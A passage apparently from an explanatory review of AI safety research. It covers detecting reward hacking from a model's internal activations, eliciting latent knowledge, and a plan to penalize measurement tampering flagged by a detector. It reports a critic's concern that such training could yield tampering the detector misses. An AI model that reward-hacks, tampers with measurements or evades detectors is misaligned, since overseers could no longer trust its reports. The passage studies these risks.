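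Other recent work has similar gaps. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of reward hacking often appear in a model's internal activity before they appear in its final answer, which could let a developer step in early. The study used only one reward-hacking benchmark, and the timing of the signs varied by model. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (October 2026) pointed out that researchers had tested a range of methods for extracting hidden knowledge on models not built to resist them.

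Roger and colleagues also want to train AI systems not to tamper, by lowering the reward whenever a detector finds tampering. In an online discussion of this plan, a critic argued that if tampering was the best way to earn reward, training would probably produce behavior that had most of the same effects but that the detector didn't count as tampering. A defender hoped that tampering would look so different inside the model that a fixed detector would be enough. To test this, researchers would have to train an AI against such a detector and then check for themselves whether the diamond was still there.
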